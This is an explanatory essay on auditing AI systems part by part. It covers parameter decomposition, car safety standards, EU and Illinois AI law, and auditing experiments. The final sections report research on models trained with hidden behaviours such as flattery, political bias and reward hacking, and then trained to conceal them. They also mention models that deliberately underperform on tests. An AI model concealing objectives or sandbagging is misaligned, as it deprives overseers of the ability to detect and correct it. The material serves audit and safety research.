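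The program rewarded low numbers, so the low figure of 205 is not by itself evidence that the model is modular. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original number. Each time, the program used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, on a slightly stricter definition of use. The number in use therefore seems to depend on the model rather than on how many pieces are available.

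Many pieces had a recognizable use. In one attention layer, a piece responded to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be". The researchers tested whether the texts that activated each piece had something in common by mixing in an unrelated text and asking language models to pick it out. The pieces did about as well as the parts found by leading alternative methods, once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

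The attention pieces also give a reason to doubt that heads are the right parts to list. Researchers often find a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the word just before the current one. This model has such a head in its second layer, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent words. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to two pieces whose weights extend over several heads. Removing the interaction between these pieces destroyed attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them substantially. Most other pieces in the matrices that direct attention also have weights in every head. Such spread is only weak evidence of a shared computation, but the intervention confirms one for the previous-word behaviour.

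The choice of test affects the size of the circuits too. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers selected pieces using only the importance scores, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket, but this circuit failed completely against the adversary. A search that included the adversary produced a far more intricate circuit. The 14 pieces show some of the main pathways, but not the whole mechanism.

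### How faithful the pieces are

If the pieces are the model's real parts, the important ones should reproduce its predictions. The table gives the prediction loss in several conditions, leaving out the remainder Δ. The last column gives the percentage of its training computation that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training matched |
|---|---|---|
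| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together perform close to the original network because training pushes their sum towards the original weights. Using only the important pieces reduces performance more than the small differences in loss suggest, because most of the computation in training goes into the last small improvements. The paper compares this with an earlier experiment on GPT-4, in which replacing the activity at a single layer with a sparse reconstruction raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the computation. The comparison is only rough because the models are so different.

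The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. The next table shows how much the model's predictions changed when the adversary had more steps to search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. It measures the change as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are the same.

| Steps of adversarial search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
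| Divergence from the original model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

The model still produced somewhat coherent text at 20 steps, but its predictions had broken down by 160. Removing or weakening pieces with low importance scores can therefore destroy the model's behaviour, so the decomposition meets its defining requirement only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect better methods to improve it. Some of the failures may be harmless accumulations of noise, but the divergence does not show how many.

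### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a *transcoder*, a separate network that learns to imitate one of the model's layers using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also contribute to later layers. Transcoders do not have to use the model's weights, so they may reach similar results in a different way from the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. For the same number of active parts, the loss rose less with parameter decomposition than with transcoders trained in the usual way, under three ways of counting parts. But parameter decomposition had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained transcoders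 on the final output too, parameter decomposition no longer did better in general, and some transcoders outperformed it.

Those transcoders performed much worse outside the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activity at every layer, and they raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way. When each one instead received the imperfect output of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on each other's output did badly when given the original model's activity. With parameter decomposition, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions and when only one layer was replaced. The researchers conclude that transcoders trained on each other's output had learned to correct each other's errors. This is another case of compensating errors, here in a tool for explaining networks.

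Transcoders also used almost all the units they were given. When the researchers enlarged a transcoder from about 4,000 to 32,000 units, 57 percent of the units in the small version had more than one close match in the large one, which suggests that the method had split them into narrower units. For parameter decomposition, the figure was 2.7 percent between the smallest and largest versions.

### Editing a piece by hand

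A correct division into parts should let researchers change one behaviour without disturbing others. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after characters such as a colon. This is hard because colons have many other uses. They chose a part that responded to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o".

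The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the same matrix. With only 10 training examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this behaviour because a few pieces seemed to be involved only in it. The experiment shows that someone can use a piece's apparent function to plan a change. It doesn't yet show that this works better than ordinary training, or that it works for behaviours without a dedicated piece.

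### Whether another run finds the same pieces

If the weights completely determined the parts, running the method again from a different random start should give the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| What the researchers compared | Average best match |
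|---|---|
| Write directions of the pieces | 0.48 |
| Read directions of the pieces | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 (cross-layer: 0.35) |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 (cross-layer: 0.61) |

Before training, the figures for the pieces were 0.13 for either direction and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the runs do have something in common. The number of pieces in use was also stable, but a typical piece has no close counterpart in another run. Ordinary transcoders are much more consistent. The differences between runs may mean that neither run found the best decomposition, or that several are equally good.

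The method also rests on assumptions that the results cannot confirm. One is that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Another is that pieces are simple if they have rank one and are rarely needed, but the researchers have no general measure of simplicity to justify this. They observed pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activity was positive or negative.

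Bushnaq and colleagues consider parts that met all their criteria to be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions. Neural networks may learn so well because so many different solutions work. In that case, two runs of a decomposition method could return different parts without either being wrong.

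## What can be audited part by part

An auditor who approves a system by checking its parts relies on three claims. For example, a car might have one component that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and another that sets the speed.

- *Specification*: someone has stated what each component should do, for example estimate the distance to within half a metre.
- *Isolated test*: each component meets its specification when engineers test it without the other.
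- *Composition*: the properties of the components combine into the property that the auditor wants from the whole car.

Suppose the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres. Given the true distance, the speed controller stays within 1 km/h of the safe speed, and each metre of error in the distance changes its choice by at most 4 km/h. The car's speed is then wrong by at most

1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 km/h

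An engineer can calculate this without running the components together, but only if all three limits hold in every situation the car will meet.

### Which claims survive whole-system tuning

Whole-system tuning can make any of the three claims false. An ordinary layer has no specification. If the car's two components have specifications but developers train them only on the final speed, both may fail their isolated tests even though the car drives correctly, because their errors compensate for each other. Components that pass their tests may still not combine as expected. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, every concept score can be correct and still leak information that the final answer depends on.

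Some arrangements protect some of the claims.

| Arrangement | Specification | Isolated test | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trained only on the final output | None | No standard to test against | Unknown |
| Part trained to a standard, then frozen | Yes | Stays valid for the same kinds of input | Depends on how other parts use its output |
| Interface with its own training targets | Yes, for the values at the interface | Needs repeating after further training | Fails if information leaks or takes another route |
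| Fixed filter on the output | Yes | Stays valid | Holds for the property that the filter enforces |

A frozen part still does the same thing with a given input, but its effect on the whole system can change. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) taught language models hidden behaviours by training a small correction to their weights. The models often confessed to the behaviour when asked. The researchers then froze this correction, trained a second one to prevent confessions, and added the two together. The models confessed far less often, although the first correction had not changed. Testing a model with only the first correction would therefore have overstated how often the combined model would confess.

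A filter outside the model gives the strongest guarantee. If a fixed program caps every speed command at 30 km/h, and no command can bypass it, the car never receives a command above 30 km/h, no matter how developers trained the network. But the filter can enforce only what it can check. A rule against driving towards pedestrians needs a pedestrian detector, so the guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy. If the filter is itself a trained network, developers also have to be careful about training the main model on outputs that pass it, because this can favour harmful outputs that the filter misses.

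### Units in car safety standards

Car makers have long relied on all three claims. ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing accidents caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), engineers identify hazards, set a safety goal for each, and derive requirements from these goals, first for the software as a whole and eventually for each *unit*, a component that they can develop separately. They then test from single units up to the complete software. Each hazard has a risk level from A to D, which its requirements inherit and which determines how rigorous the work has to be. Under the standard, engineers should also limit the size of components and give each one a coherent function.

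Salay and colleagues found that learned components fit this scheme badly. The scheme assumes that engineers fully specify each component, but a training set is only a list of examples. Engineers can require a component to identify pedestrians, but probably nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as one. About 40 percent of the 34 techniques that the standard listed for units did not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes makes no sense for a table of weights. Other techniques apply without changes, such as testing inputs at the limits of their range or breaking connections to see how the component fails.

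The problem is worse when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues concluded that the unit in the usual sense then "no longer exists". Even if researchers find parts with distinct functions in the trained network, retraining on slightly different data could change those parts arbitrarily. That worry looks too strong for fine-tuning, since Prakash and colleagues later found that the attention heads that tracked objects in boxes kept their role. It remains serious when developers retrain a network from scratch.

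Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such end-to-end systems, and that it allow learned components only inside a conventionally programmed architecture. They also suggested ways to manage without complete specifications:

- A partial specification can state that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which lets the software reject some false detections. It does nothing about pedestrians whom the detector misses.
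- A "safety envelope" limits the learned component to choosing among actions already known to be safe.
- Two pedestrian detectors with different designs and training data can reveal a possible failure when they disagree.

A system's reliability can depend heavily on how its parts combine. Suppose a system has two pedestrian detectors, and each misses one pedestrian in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. If both fail only in the same fog, they miss the same one in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. Testing each detector separately gives the same miss rates in both cases, so engineers have to test them on the same scenes.

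A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and proposed new ones where it found gaps. In December 2024, ISO published an official supplement, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The supplement therefore focuses on principles for building an *assurance argument* for each project, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its use in the vehicle.

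ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for risks from malfunctions and builds on ISO 21448 for systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. Its abstract describes a concern with unsafe behaviour "at the vehicle level", but the document also has sections on testing AI components and validating the whole AI system, and an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. It also covers re-evaluating the assurance argument while vehicles are in use and approving a system again after retraining. This approach suits learned components better because a test of a part can count as evidence in the assurance argument even if the part has no complete specification.

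### Who answers for a modified model

Lawmakers have to assign responsibility even when engineers cannot separate the parts. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) first covers companies that use another company's model unmodified, and it divides responsibility at the interface between the two companies' products. If company A supplies a model and company B builds it into a product, A is the provider of the model and B may be the provider of the resulting system. If A has clearly excluded the EU market and B sells its product there anyway, B becomes the provider of the model too.

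Fine-tuning has no such interface, because it changes the weights. Under the guidelines, as the news outlet PYMNTS quotes them, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only after "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, gives the indicative criterion as using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to exceed 10²⁵. Simpler thresholds apply to modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, adds that a modifier's duties cover only the modification.

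Computation is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated subjects, yet required only a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training. A company that did this would normally fall far below the threshold, although the Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the threshold is only indicative.

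Limiting a modifier's duties to the modification works for records of the data and computation they added. It works less well for behaviour, because the old and new weights interact, and the effects of that interaction can't be attributed to either set alone. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

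### What audit laws examine

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely following those of California and New York, with the audits as one of its main additions.

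The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers rather than of models or their parts. Developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new or substantially modified model. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority.

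The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read them at its offices or restrict note-taking. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model. The developer's plan must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside experts in those assessments, so an audit can reveal that the company skipped a promised test, but will not necessarily reveal that a test was bad.

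The Act mostly treats a model as a single unit. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. But it does require one judgement about components, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This test doesn't require dividing responsibility into shares, because the model contributed if the harm occurs only when it and the other software work together.

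DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois law the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. A discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license organizations to audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### Experiments with auditors

Experiments can test whether looking inside a model helps an auditor. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then searched for it, and three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This is good evidence that audits can find a concealed objective, but the number of successful teams does not show how much they owed to internal evidence, behavioural tests or training data. The same people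 also cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four versions. The model learned the behaviour either from fictional documents describing it or from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the model not to confess, either on examples of unrevealing answers or with a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

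The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all behavioural. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts:

- Letting the model continue raw text, without the format of a conversation, raised success to 58.0 percent.
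- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2 percent.
- Forcing its reply to begin with chosen words raised success to 51.6 percent.

Without the automatic prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

Five other tools used the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activity in words), and *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activity and compares the answers. The table shows how these tools changed the success rate, on average, compared with chat alone.

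| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties as well | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties as well | −3.8 points |

Internal evidence helped on the easiest models but hindered the investigation on the hardest. The averages include one especially bad tool, steering towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Models steered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

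Some of the success of behavioural methods probably came from recovering training data. Having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest document-trained models, which had learned from this kind of text. In another case, a model praised the work of researchers at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, as in its training data, which gave the investigator the clue. Such methods may work less well on behaviour that nobody described or demonstrated during training.

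Results can also be poor when a tool finds something relevant but the investigator doesn't follow it up. In a model that wrote fake solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found directions related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and expect it may narrow as investigators improve.

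*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) studied audits of models with planted biases. The investigator had 15 turns, and each use of an internal tool took two of them, so using one helped only if it revealed more than the questions it replaced. The success of audits that used only behaviour correlated at 0.79 with how often the model stated its bias. Behavioural audits therefore work best on models that openly reveal what the auditor is looking for, and developers cannot count on that in a model that conceals something.

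### Whether tests of the whole must carry the weight

These results suggest that an audit should rely mainly on tests of the whole system. People suffer harm from what the whole system does, and an auditor can test its behaviour without knowing the right way to divide it into parts. Behavioural tools also outperformed internal ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison.

This view's weakness is that a test covers only the inputs someone tries. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

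Supporters of internal evidence can argue that it is useful even when it doesn't explain the whole model. The investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to directions related to regulation and criticism of government. It used this internal evidence to decide what to ask, then confirmed the bias from the answers. This use avoids much of the difficulty with identifiability, because a lead does not have to be the only correct description of the model. But two behavioural tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, so internal evidence was helpful but not necessary in this case.

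An auditor may learn more by comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI investigator given such comparisons identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than one that could only question the model. The same work suggests that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so the method may do worse on behaviour that comes from broader training.

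An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 87 percent of such behaviours, as the best tool did on the easiest models, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1.5 percent. If it detects only 22 percent, the average on the hardest models, the suspicion falls only to 8 percent. The auditor of a real model does not know which detection rate applies. This benchmark also does not test the assumption about false alarms, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour.
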